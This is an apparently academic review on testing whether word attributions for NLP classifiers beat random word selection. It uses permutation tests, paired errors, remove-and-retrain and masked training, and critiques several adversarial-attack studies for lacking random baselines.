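The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the guided set as one of the possible choices, so $p$ can never be zero. Its smallest value is 0.01 with 99 draws and 0.001 with 999. Drawing only from words the guided arm did not choose makes $p$ too small, because it excludes the random sets most likely to match the guided one.

In the six-word additive sentence, deleting "dull" and "lifeless" does more damage than deleting any of the other 14 pairs, so the exact $p$ is 1/15, or 0.067. No attribution can get a lower $p$ on this sentence with a budget of two. A larger $R$ doesn't help, because on average one random draw in 15 will be the best pair. A text needs at least 20 possible sets for $p$ to reach 0.05.

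Pooling texts removes this limit. If an attribution finds the best pair in each of two such sentences, only one of the $15 \times 15 = 225$ combinations does as much total damage, and $p$ falls to 0.004. For a whole dataset, the experimenter can average the damage from the first random draw over all the texts, then from the second, and so on, and compare the resulting $R$ random averages with the guided average using the same formula.

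Having few datasets causes the same difficulty as having a short text. Saifullah and colleagues compared explanation methods by treating each combination of dataset and model as one observation. They used a Friedman test to check for any difference among the methods, then Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which compare two methods using the ranks of their paired differences. For question answering they had one dataset and four models, which is too few to compare pairs of methods, because even if one method wins in all four cases, the two-sided $p$ is 2/16, or 0.125.

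The permutation test checks whether the ranking did better than chance on the given texts, while the bootstrap estimates how much the average excess might change with other texts from the same source. With thousands of texts, an excess too small to matter can have a tiny $p$, so the bootstrap interval is more useful to report. Testing several attributions or budgets also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Saifullah and colleagues use Holm's, which multiplies the smallest $p$ by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

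### Two worked contrasts

Published attack results usually consist of two percentages and a sample size. That is enough for a rough standard error, treating the arms as if they had used separate samples of $n$ texts each:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For TextFooler on movie reviews, the accuracies after editing were 11.5% and 68.3% on 1,000 texts. The gap of 56.8 points has a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% interval from about 53 to 60.

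In the comparison of search methods by Yoo and colleagues, leave-one-out order succeeded on 17.8% of 500 movie reviews and random order on 17.6%, using GloVe synonyms. The difference of 0.2 points has a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% confidence interval from −4.5 to 4.9. These percentages alone therefore don't show that the two orders are equally good, because the ranking could help by nearly five points or do harm.

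Both studies ran the two arms on the same texts, though, so these standard errors are probably too large. Some texts are easy to damage whichever words change, and others resist everything. This raises or lowers both arms together and cancels when each text's results are subtracted. For yes-or-no outcomes, only the texts on which the arms disagree affect the comparison. If $b$ texts fail only in the guided arm and $c$ only in the random arm, the gap is $(b - c)/n$ and its standard error is

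$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

In the 500 reviews, leave-one-out order had one more success than random order, so $b - c = 1$. If the two orders succeeded independently, they would disagree on about 146 reviews. But under such tight constraints, most reviews either have no damaging edit or have one that both orders reach. Suppose the orders disagreed on 11 reviews, with $b = 6$ and $c = 5$. The standard error would then be 0.7 points, instead of 2.4 under independence, and the interval would run from −1.1 to 1.5, which would rule out a large benefit from the ranking.

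Pairing reduces the standard error less for TextFooler. The gap of 56.8 points means that guided and random edits led to different outcomes on at least 568 of the 1,000 texts. Even if every text that failed under random edits also failed under guided ones, the standard error would fall only from 1.8 to 1.6 points.

For falls in probability, pairing works through the correlation between the arms:

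$$\text{Var}(G - Q) = \text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(Q) - 2\,\text{Cov}(G, Q)$$

where $G$ is a text's guided damage and $Q$ its random average. Pairing narrows the interval whenever the covariance is positive. It would widen it if the texts most vulnerable to guided edits were the ones that best resisted random edits, which can happen when some texts depend on a single word and others on many. The same reasoning applies to comparisons between two explanation methods. *CASE* (2025), a study of image classifiers, hides the top 5% of each image according to each method and runs a paired $t$-test on the falls in confidence.

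Pairing can make the comparison considerably more precise. Using a paired Wilcoxon test on 200 BoolQ questions, Tropeano and colleagues detected a drop in Llama-2's comprehensiveness from 0.282 to 0.267 after removing one layer. Readers can't run a paired test on two published averages, so researchers who include a random arm should release the result for each text in each arm.

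## Studies that choose words with LIME, SHAP or gradients

Several attack studies choose words with a named explanation method but don't compare it with random selection. Their success rates alone don't show that the explanation found the right words, because other parts of the design could have produced the same numbers.

### SHAP on fact-checking texts

*Smart Lexical Search for Label Flipping Adversial Attack* (Gutiérrez-Megías, Jiménez-Zafra and colleagues, 2024) attacked a RoBERTa classifier that judges whether evidence supports a claim. The attack used 405 texts from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In the first arm, SHAP chose two to five words per text, depending on the text's length, and a character-level rule made a small change to each word. The second arm applied the same rule to every word in turn, undoing each edit before trying the next. The third arm did the same but left the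 edits in place. The study repeated all three arms with synonyms instead of character changes.

| Words edited | Labels changed, character rule | Queries | Labels changed, synonyms | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to five chosen by SHAP | 25.4% | 4.7 | 24.1% | 86.5 |
| Every word, one at a time | 49.6% | 43.1 | 18.2% | 46.3 |
| Every word, edits kept | 91.6% | 665.5 | 30.1% | 1,931.9 |

With the character rule, the SHAP arm had half the success rate of trying every word singly and used about a ninth of the queries. Any method that edits two to five words needs only about five queries, so choosing the words at random would have used just as few. Random selection would also have been much faster, since the SHAP arm took 13.6 seconds per text, compared with 3.1 seconds for trying every word.

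Whether random words would have changed as many labels depends on how many words in each text can change the label on their own. The one-at-a-time arm found at least one such word in 49.6% of texts, but the search stopped at the first one. It made roughly one query per word, so the texts probably had about 45 words each. We can model a random arm as editing four of the 45 words, with the label changing whenever those four include a word that can change it alone.

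| Words that can change the label alone, in each vulnerable text | Labels changed by four random edits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 12.3% |
| 7 | 25.0% |
| 10 | 32.2% |

If each vulnerable text has only one such word, SHAP's 25.4% is a strong result. If each has seven, SHAP did no better than chance, and if each has ten, it did worse. The published figures fit all of these cases. Gutiérrez-Megías and colleagues could have counted the words by letting the one-at-a-time arm continue after its first success. (The calculation leaves out texts whose label changes only after several edits together, so a random arm might do somewhat better than the table suggests.)

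With synonym replacements, the SHAP arm beat the one-at-a-time arm, even though the one-at-a-time arm tried every word. SHAP's ranking may not be the reason. Several edits together can change a label that no single edit changes. The SHAP arm may also have tried more synonyms for each word, since it used 86 queries to edit at most five words.

The study's main proposal is a hybrid attack. It first tries editing each word on its own, then edits the words SHAP selects, then works through the whole text again while keeping its edits. With the character rule, it changed 70.8% of labels and used 64 queries per text. The first stage alone changed 49.6%, so the other two added about 21 points. Replacing SHAP's words with random ones in the second stage would show how many of those points depend on SHAP. The paper instead compares the hybrid with complete attacks such as TextFooler, which changed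 67.6% of labels with 109 queries but also edits words differently.

### Explanations of a different model

The fact-checking experiment could not have tested an explanation of the RoBERTa classifier, even with a random arm, because Gutiérrez-Megías and colleagues computed the SHAP scores on another model, a DistilBERT classifier that sorts sentences from movie reviews into positive and negative. In an invented claim such as "the acclaimed director was born in 1962", a sentiment classifier would probably rank "acclaimed" highest, whereas a fact-checker should give more weight to "1962". Even SHAP scores that described the sentiment classifier perfectly could therefore lead to editing the wrong words.

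If SHAP's words had beaten random ones anyway, the most likely reason would be the kind of word chosen. A sentiment classifier probably gives more weight to adjectives and nouns than to words like "the", and a rule that uses neither model could do the same. Separating these effects requires three arms: random words, words from SHAP on the sentiment classifier, and words from SHAP on RoBERTa itself. The difference between the two SHAP arms would measure the value of explaining RoBERTa instead of the sentiment classifier.

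Using one model's explanation to choose words for attacking another makes more sense when both models do the same task, as in the Polish study by Chrabąszcz and colleagues. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (Chiramal and Soh, 2025) does this for sentiment classification. It uses LIME to find influential words, replaces them with synonyms, and keeps the versions that fool at least half of a set of stand-in models. The main test used 12 versions of one eight-word text, "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability." BERT changed its label on 11 of the 12, Funnel on four, RoBERTa on one and DistilBERT on none.

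The study has no random baseline, and every version of this text listed in the paper changes the word "Poor". The text has only eight words, so Chiramal and Soh could have tried synonyms for each one and computed the exact average for random selection. There are signs that other edits would have worked too. One successful version only changes "Poor" to "poor", and a model whose output changes with a capital letter may be sensitive to many other small edits. PWWS, the paper's comparison attack, replaced "possibility", "lack" and "assurance" without changing "Poor". It needed three edits instead of one, so "Poor" may still be the most effective single word to change.

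Chiramal and Soh then found that the version with "short stability" also fooled XLM-RoBERTa, RoBERTa and Funnel. But they had already tested the 12 versions on RoBERTa and Funnel, and this was almost certainly the only version that fooled RoBERTa. Only XLM-RoBERTa was new, and it chose the wrong label with 50.2% confidence. For a fair comparison, the random baseline would also need to use the best of 12 versions.

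### AdvChar

In *Attacking interpretable NLP systems*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) explain the same classifier they attack, which avoids the problem of borrowed explanations. Their method, AdvChar, ranks words with SHAP, LIME or saliency maps (a gradient method) and changes a character in one word after another. It stops when the label changes or when the order of the words in the explanation changes too much. On SST-2, the average success rate over seven classifiers was 64.7% with SHAP, 69.6% with LIME and 73.4% with saliency maps. Each attack changed about two characters.

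The AdvChar study doesn't test random word selection either. Abdukhamidov and colleagues compare AdvChar with TextBugger, an older attack that averaged 68.9% on the same classifiers and changed about nine characters per text. They credit AdvChar's advantage partly to its use of explanations, but TextBugger also edits words differently and stops under different conditions, and either difference could affect the number of characters changed.

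The three explanation methods share an edit rule, so comparing them with each other is more informative. Saliency maps beat SHAP by 8.7 points, so at least one of them must score more than 4 points above or below a random order, though that could mean that SHAP is worse than random. The stopping rule may also contribute to the gap. Each run measures the shift in the explanation with its own explanation method, so a method whose word ranking is more stable allows more edits.

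Another AdvChar experiment suggests that random edits would have done a lot of damage. Retraining three classifiers on SST-2 texts with AdvChar's symbols inserted at random cut its success rate from between 62% and 79%, depending on the explanation method, to 24% or 25%. Much of the original damage therefore probably came from unfamiliar symbols, which would be just as unfamiliar in randomly chosen words.

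Abdukhamidov and colleagues also tested the edited texts on classifiers other than the one explained. On SST-2, texts edited with SHAP explanations of Electra changed BERT's label 72% of the time, close to the 75% for texts edited with explanations of BERT itself. Texts edited for CANINE, which reads characters instead of word pieces, changed GPT-2's label only 10% of the time. These figures don't separate the effect of choosing words with another model's explanation from the effect of the character changes, because the edited texts contain both. If the test included only texts that had already changed the first classifier's label, the 72% and 75% are also percentages of different sets of texts.

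The results on AG News need an explanation before anyone relies on them. For each of the seven classifiers, the success rate with LIME is exactly 5 points higher on AG News than on SST-2, and the number of queries is 1.94 times as high. Separate experiments would almost never produce the same difference and the same ratio for all seven.

### Explainability and robustness of hate-speech classifiers

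*Exploiting Explainability to Design Adversarial Attacks and Evaluate Attack Resilience* (Kumbam, Syed and colleagues, 2025) studies how the explainability of hate-speech classifiers relates to their robustness. It defines new metrics for this relationship, based on explanation-guided attacks.

There could well be a trade-off between the two. A classifier that relies on a single slur is easy to explain, and editing that one word is enough to fool it. But guided edits also do a lot of damage to a classifier that handles any edited text badly, whether or not the explanation is any good. Consider two invented classifiers, with the fall in accuracy in points:

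| | Guided edits | Random edits | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Classifier B | 45 | 5 | 40 |

When random edits are used as a baseline, B's explanations are much better than A's at finding the words that matter, and B is also more robust. Guided edits alone also show that B is more robust, but they make A's explanations look more informative, which suggests a trade-off between robustness and informative explanations.

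Even with a random-selection baseline, comparing a few classifiers would be weak evidence of a trade-off between explainability and robustness. Three classifiers can be ranked in only six ways, so if the two properties were unrelated, the two rankings would still be exact opposites one time in six. The classifiers might also differ in architecture or pretraining, either of which could affect both measures. It would be more convincing to train many versions of one architecture, measure explainability by excess degradation, and measure robustness with an attack that doesn't use the explanation.

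### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

Tuck and Verma did include random word selection when they tested Guided Perturbation Sensitivity, the method described earlier that detects altered text by masking 20 words one at a time. They tested it on 18 combinations of three datasets, three attacks and two classifiers. They also selected words with gradients, with attention rollout, which follows the model's attention weights through its layers, and with Grad-SAM, which combines attention weights with gradients. In this table, detection accuracy is averaged over the 18 combinations, and movement is the average cosine distance by which masking a word shifts the classifier's internal representation.

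| Words chosen by | Detection accuracy | Movement, ordinary text | Movement, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 88.5% | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| Grad-SAM | 84.6% | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| Attention rollout | 79.1% | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| Random | 77.5% | 0.013 | 0.026 |

The movement columns are close to a direct test of word choice. Masking a gradient-chosen word moved the representation only about 8% further than masking a random one. The difference may be small partly because 20 words is a large share of a short text. An AG News article has about 43 words, so a random draw of 20 includes, on average, nearly half of the words the gradients select. Tuck and Verma found that masking five words gave over 98% of the detection performance of masking 50, and a comparison at five words would leave much less overlap between the random and gradient-chosen words.

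In detecting altered texts, gradients beat random selection in all 18 settings, by 2.2 to 14.9 points. But random selection still achieved 71% of the gradients' improvement over guessing, assuming half the test texts were altered and guessing would be right 50% of the time. On IMDB reviews altered by DeepWordBug, a character-level attack, gradients were right 95.8% and 96.8% of the time on the two classifiers. Those results alone would lead a reader to give the gradients far too much credit, because random selection was right 93.6% and 92.9% of the time. The two existing detectors in the comparison were right between 77.5% and 85.9% of the time.

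Part of the detection gap may come from the importance scores given to the detector, which were all 1 in the random arm. Attention rollout gave the detector scores that varied from word to word, but did only 1.6 points better than random selection. Varied scores alone are therefore not much use, so the advantage of gradients must come from either more informative scores or better word choice. Settling which would take two more arms, one with gradient-chosen words and every score set to 1, and one with random words and their real gradient scores.

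Tuck and Verma also provide separate evidence that gradients choose better words for this purpose, since they knew which words each attack had altered. In tests on Yelp reviews with RoBERTa, the 20 words with the highest gradient scores included more than 80% of the altered words when an attack had changed between one and six. Random selection found fewer, particularly in heavily altered texts. However, TextFooler and BERT-Attack had edited those words because they influenced the classifier, so they are not typical of words in ordinary text, and the result is not quite a test of faithfulness.

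Finding the altered words also doesn't always improve detection. The correlation between finding them and detection performance was 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler, but −0.10 for DeepWordBug. Each correlation is based on 24 results from four selection methods in the same six settings, so it is weaker evidence than 24 independent results would be.

### Attacks and explanation tests with a random arm

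Random baselines are easier to find in studies designed to compare explanations. *MASE* (2025) compares LIME, SHAP and gradient rankings with a random ranking of the words, and argues that any effective explanation should beat the random ranking because it uses no information about the model. The 2026 studies *DocXEval*, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* and *TabSHAP* also include random deletion orders.

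Two of the attacks described earlier, *LimeAttack* and *PivotAttack*, tested random word selection in place of their own method, and the success rate fell by less than 10 points in each. The way each attack chooses words suggests why the drop was small and why it doesn't show that explanations contain little information.

*LimeAttack* has no access to the classifier's scores, so it fits LIME to labels alone. It also uses only as many masked copies as the text has words, so a 20-word review gets 20 copies, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 and *MASE* used 1,000. Many of the 20 copies will keep the original label, and these do little to distinguish one word's importance from another's. The random arm is a fair test of this rough version of LIME, but it can't show how well LIME would do with more copies or with class scores. *LimeAttack* also reports that when scores are available,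 explanation methods have no significant advantage over leave-one-out.

*PivotAttack* (March 2026) looks for a pivot set, a small set of words that keeps the label the same while the other words are masked at random. For the review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it chose "great" and "character". This search is close to a test of sufficiency, but the attack then edits the chosen words, which works only if the label depends on them. When words are redundant, a set can be sufficient without being necessary. In the sentence where either "dull" or "lifeless" is enough for a negative label, "dull" alone qualifies as a pivot set, but replacing it leaves the label negative because "lifeless" is still there.

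*PivotAttack* also goes on to edit other words if editing the whole set fails and it has queries left. An attack that starts with a poor random set can therefore still succeed, which would narrow the gap further. A version that edited only the chosen set, with the same number of words in both arms, would be a better test of the selection method.

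## Edited text that differs from the training data

A classifier is trained on complete sentences, so deleting or masking words gives it text unlike its training data. Its score may then fall because the text is unusual, regardless of what evidence was removed. In the earlier example, the edit that produced "the plot is and lifeless" removed evidence that the review is negative, but it also made the sentence ungrammatical, and either change could lower the score.

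Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much accuracy an image classifier can lose when edited images differ from its training data. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a classifier trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there. The difference from the training data may account for less than the 63 points that retraining recovered, because the new classifier may rely on features that the old one did not use.

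The more words an edit changes, the more the text differs from the training data. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted words from the inputs of three BERT classifiers. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, and deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26. These losses reflect both the missing evidence and the unfamiliarity of the edited text.

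Masking every word separates the two better, since almost no evidence is left and the most accurate strategy is to name the commonest class every time. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* reports that classifiers trained only on unmasked text do worse than this, so the masks themselves must push them towards particular classes. (If two classes are equally common, any fixed answer scores 50%, and the probabilities are more informative. A classifier that gives a fully masked review a 95% chance of being negative is reacting to the masks.)

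### When the random arm cancels the effect

Subtracting the random average removes the effect of mangling the text if guided and random edits make it equally strange, as in the earlier example where that effect was 0.5. But guided edits usually remove more content words than random ones, and the gaps they leave may confuse the classifier more.

Even when random and ranked removal produce inputs that are equally unlike the training data, the ceiling effect described earlier can hide a good ranking. Random removal had already reduced accuracy on the ImageNet photographs to 0.5%, so no ranking could have reduced it by more than another half point.

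Leave-one-out scores words by deleting them, so it can also give a high score to a word that matters only because the sentence is malformed without it. The guided arm then deletes the same word, and the prediction changes again for the same reason. The score correctly predicts how the classifier handles malformed text, but a reader will probably take it to describe how the classifier handles the intact review.

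Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a classifier's response to strange text depends on factors the training data doesn't determine, such as the random starting weights. They reject the usual form of the objection because, they say, replacing words in a single trained classifier's input is clearly what caused any drop. They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never appeared in training, so its score is largely arbitrary. Every word's leave-one-out importance is then the word's own score minus that arbitrary number.

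One check for this is to train several copies of the classifier from different starting weights and compare the excess. Large differences between equally accurate copies would be a warning sign, although the copies may also differ because they learned to rely on different words.

The edit rule also affects how much accuracy a classifier loses. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens from texts in five ways, so any difference in accuracy came from the method of removal. Accuracy fell least when they substituted BERT's mask token or blocked the model's attention to the removed tokens. On SST-2, setting the embeddings to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using mask tokens did, and deleting the tokens lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. For a classifier that nobody can retrain, the easiest precaution is to choose the edit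 rule that lowers accuracy least when random tokens are removed.

### Removing words and retraining

Hooker and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR). Applied to text, it works as follows.

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every text in the training and test sets.
2. Remove the same share of top-ranked words, say 10%, from every text in both sets.
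3. Train a new classifier on the edited training set and measure its accuracy on the edited test set.
4. Repeat with other shares and several random starts.

The random baseline repeats the same steps with randomly chosen words, including retraining separate classifiers. The ranking beats chance if classifiers trained without its top words are less accurate than those trained without random words.

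On three image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a related method all did worse than random removal at every tested share of the input removed, although the same rankings had seemed to work on the original classifier. Word rankings have done better. Pham and colleagues applied the test to leave-one-out on SST-2, where accuracy was 92.62% before any removal.

| Words removed | Accuracy, leave-one-out | Accuracy, random | Excess loss (points) |
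|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.59% | 89.22% | 14.63 |
| 20% | 68.94% | 87.75% | 18.81 |
| 30% | 67.89% | 85.62% | 17.73 |

Strange text can't easily explain these gaps, because each classifier had trained on text with the same kind of damage.

Madsen and colleagues tested up to four ranking methods on eight datasets with two architectures, recomputing the ranking after each round of masking. They measured the area between the guided and random performance curves as a percentage of the area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked. Of the 56 results, 48 were reliably above zero and three were reliably below it. Integrated gradients scored 56.7% on SNLI with RoBERTa but −13.9% with an LSTM, so a ranking method that beats random masking on one classifier may do worse than random on another.

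The main drawback is that retraining produces a different classifier from the one the attribution explained. The newsgroup classifier described at the start relied on "Posting". A classifier retrained without that word could learn from other header words or the content of the posts. Its accuracy might hardly fall, and a correct attribution would then look no better than random selection. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates an architecture on a task rather than a particular trained model.

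An artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues use to defend retraining also illustrates this drawback. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the label, but all 16 share random noise that is much stronger than the signal. When the 12 uninformative features are removed first, a linear model quickly loses accuracy without retraining, while a retrained model loses none until all 12 are gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining gives a good score to a completely wrong ranking. But the formula for the data implies that the original model uses the 12 features to subtract the shared noise, so a ranking that puts them first is partly right about what the model depends on, even though they carry no information about the label.

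Guided removal can also reveal the label to the retrained classifier. Madsen and colleagues give the example of "and", which is slightly more common in positive reviews. Suppose an attribution ranks it high in positive reviews but not in negative ones. After removal, only negative reviews contain "and", and a new classifier can learn that the word indicates a negative review. Random removal doesn't depend on the label, so it doesn't reveal it. The leak in guided removal makes the guided ranking look worse than it is.

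The result also depends on how the random baseline selects what to remove. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (ROAR), compared two random baselines on photographs of birds. After half of each image was removed and the classifier retrained, accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle, although neither baseline used any information about the classifier. Smoothing an attribution map, which cannot add such information, improved its ROAR score in at least 74 of 81 comparisons. Some image attributions may therefore beat scattered random pixels just because they select solid patches.

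Song and colleagues did not test text, but rankings that select whole phrases might have a similar advantage there. A random baseline that removes runs of words of the same lengths as those phrases, one of the matched draws described earlier, would control for this.

ROAR also takes a lot of training. Testing one ranking on one dataset with five shares, two arms and five random starts requires 50 new classifiers. Madsen and colleagues considered ROAR difficult to apply even to T5, a language model from 2019, and current models are far larger.

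### Training on masked text

Another option, which takes less computation, is to train one classifier on both intact and masked text and use it to test both explanation-guided and random edits. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on intact text fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy after random removal rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between edit rules almost disappeared. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* uses a similar method and reports no loss on unmasked text, although training took about twice as many passes through the data and was unstable on two artificial question-answering tasks.

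The random baseline again edits the test texts at random, with no retraining for each ranking. Hase and colleagues report a slightly different baseline, random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the most damaging one. It therefore gives the best random result rather than the average. These are the comprehensiveness scores, in points, for LIME and random search.

| Dataset | LIME, standard training | Random search, standard training | LIME, masked training | Random search, masked training |
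|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 87.4 | 75.3 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 42.8 | 34.0 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 32.5 | 22.1 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 35.3 | 28.6 | 22.2 |

Every score fell, and random search's scores fell more than LIME's on the four datasets with longer texts. The most successful random sets probably succeeded partly because they produced text that the standard classifier handled badly. The evidence is suggestive at best, because most of the scores have margins of error of 2 to 6 points. The average damage from random sets, which is needed to calculate the excess, is also missing.

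This remedy produces a different classifier, which is fine for someone who has yet to train one but doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use. The new classifier may also learn to guess from whatever words remain, which would change the behavior to be explained.

Even when a classifier is trained on randomly masked text, guided masks can still differ from its training data. A 20-word text has 4,845 possible sets of four words, so training will rarely include the set that an attribution ranks highest. The share of tokens kept can also differ. Hase and colleagues kept at most half the tokens in their masked training examples but at least half in their comprehensiveness tests.

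### Filling the gaps with a language model

Another approach is to replace the chosen words with plausible alternatives from a language model, so that the text stays fluent. For the random baseline, the same model replaces randomly chosen words. Pham and colleagues ran ROAR this way, using BERT to replace the words before each retraining. With 10% of the words replaced, accuracy was 76.79% for leave-one-out and 89.38% for random selection. This 12.59-point difference is close to the 14.63 points found with plain deletion, so ungrammatical gaps were not the main reason for leave-one-out's advantage.

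Pham and colleagues also tested input marginalization, which uses BERT to compute the importance scores themselves. A word's score is the difference between the classifier's original output and its average output when BERT's suggestions replace the word. Input marginalization beat random selection by about as much as leave-one-out did. In six comparisons between the two rankings, the only significant result favored leave-one-out ($p = 0.037$), but Holm's correction raises that $p$-value to 0.22.

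Without retraining, which ranking did better depended on the edit rule. On SST-2, leave-one-out did more damage when the test deleted words, and input marginalization did more when BERT replaced them. Each ranking did better under the rule that had produced its scores. A random baseline can't correct for this bias, because it subtracts the same amount from both rankings' results. Testing every ranking under both rules would at least expose the bias.

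The language model often puts the original word back. BERT's first choice was the original word 49% of the time on movie reviews and 60% and 65% of the time on the other two datasets. Those edits change nothing, and they may be more common in the random arm if function words are easier to guess. Suppose BERT restores 70% of function words and 30% of content words. Ten guided edits to content words would then change seven words on average, while ten random edits, half of them to function words, would change five. Experimenters should therefore count the words that changed, as with synonym replacement.

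Ruling out the original word isn't always a good solution. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so any other word would make the text strange again. This high probability also means that input marginalization gives "hot" a score near zero, however much the classifier relies on it. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022), a study of hate-speech detection, avoids BERT because it so often predicts the original word, and instead fills the gaps with phrases from a generative language model.

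Fluent replacements can also destabilize a classifier. Hase and colleagues compared edit rules and found that averaging over a language model's replacements often reduced accuracy by over 10 points more than the best rule did. This is probably because new words can be evidence for another class, whereas a mask token is closer to neutral.

### Partly masked embeddings

Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency keep every token in place but erase part of its embedding. For a token with embedding $\mathbf{x}$ and an importance score $a$ between 0 and 1, the edited embedding is

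$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} \odot \mathbf{e}, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q).$$

Each number in a token's embedding keeps its value with probability $q$ and otherwise becomes zero. Soft comprehensiveness sets $q = 1 - a$, where $a$ is the token's importance score, so important tokens lose the most. Soft sufficiency sets $q = a$. If "dull" has a score of 0.9 and an embedding of 300 numbers, soft comprehensiveness keeps about 30 of them.

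The fairest random baseline would shuffle the scores among the tokens of the text. Suppose that in a six-word text "dull" scores 0.9, "lifeless" 0.7 and the other four words 0.1 each. The scores add up to 2.0, so soft comprehensiveness erases a third of the embedding values on average, both before and after shuffling. With new scores drawn at random between 0 and 1, it would erase about half. Huang and Chan corrected this kind of difference in the amount erased by rescaling.

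Recent studies use the soft measures without this control. Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, tested explanations of classifiers trained on texts that an algorithm had rewritten to protect privacy. They combined the soft and ordinary versions of both measures with classification performance in a single score. On the original AG News texts, with the most weight on explanations, LIME scored 0.780 and integrated gradients 0.600. The scale runs from the lowest observed results to the highest, so these figures don't show whether either method beat chance. The five classifiers had between 110 and 355 million parameters, so the results provide little evidence about current large language models.

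*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) justifies soft removal on the usual grounds that deleting whole tokens creates inputs the model is unlikely to receive in real use. But classifiers don't normally receive embeddings with 90% of their values set to zero either, since these don't correspond to any word. Training often includes a milder form of this erasure, called dropout. Pham and colleagues, for example, used a dropout rate of 10%. Unimportant tokens may therefore stay within the range the classifier was trained on, while important ones do not. Shuffling equalizes the total amount erased, but not the harm if damage to content words disrupts the classifier more than damage to function words.

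### Rare replacement words

Synonym replacement keeps the sentence whole, but the new words may be rare in the training data. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, counted how often the original and replacement words occurred in the training data. The table gives the medians.

| Attack | AG News, original | AG News, replacement | Yelp, original | Yelp, replacement |
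|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |

TextFooler and PWWS replace common words with rare ones, while BERT-Attack mostly uses words that are frequent in the classifier's training data. Many of the rare words will have appeared in BERT's pretraining text, but BERT has had few labelled examples from which to learn which class they indicate. Replacing "dull" with one of them therefore has an effect somewhat like deleting it.

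The new words could also be evidence for the wrong class. On AG News, 67% of the words that TextFooler replaced appeared most often in the correct class. Only 25% of the replacements did, which is about what would be expected from words unrelated to the topic, since AG News has four classes. TextFooler's edits there seem to have removed evidence for the correct class more than they added evidence for another. On Yelp, which has two classes, 34% of PWWS's replacements appeared most often in the correct class, well below the 50% expected by chance, so many of them favored the other class.

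A random arm with the same edit rule also inserts rare words, so the average harm from unfamiliar words cancels when the two arms are compared. It cancels only partly if the random arm selects function words, which have few synonyms and often stay unchanged. The guided arm then inserts more rare words, even though both arms have the same nominal budget. Experimenters can check for this by comparing how often the inserted words in each arm appear in the training data, or prevent most of it by allowing only replacements above a minimum frequency.

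Hauser and colleagues also trained classifiers on texts in which randomly chosen synonyms replaced important words. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp, with almost no change in accuracy on unedited text. Much of TextFooler's original success must therefore have come from the classifiers not having been trained on such replacements. They did not test random word selection on the retrained classifiers, so it is unknown how much of TextFooler's advantage over random selection would remain.

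Random edits can even undo an attack. When Hauser and colleagues masked a random 5% of the tokens in successfully attacked texts, the classifier returned to the correct label in 63% of cases on AG News and 59% on Yelp. Masking can't add evidence, so these texts must still have contained enough evidence for the correct label. Part of the result is probably due to the attacks stopping as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text close to where a small edit can change it back.

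## What a gap says about the explanation

When both arms make the same number of edits in the same way, the guided edits can do more damage than the random ones, about the same, or less. Each outcome has several possible causes, some unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

### When guided edits do more damage

The natural conclusion is that the attribution contains some information about which words influence the classifier. Experimenters should first rule out four other causes.

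| Other possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The method just prefers content words | Match the random words by part of speech |
| The guided edits leave stranger text | Use another edit rule, or a classifier trained on masked text |
| The guided arm changes more tokens | Count the changed tokens in each arm |
| The edit rule resembles the way the method computes its scores | Test the same ranking under a different edit rule |

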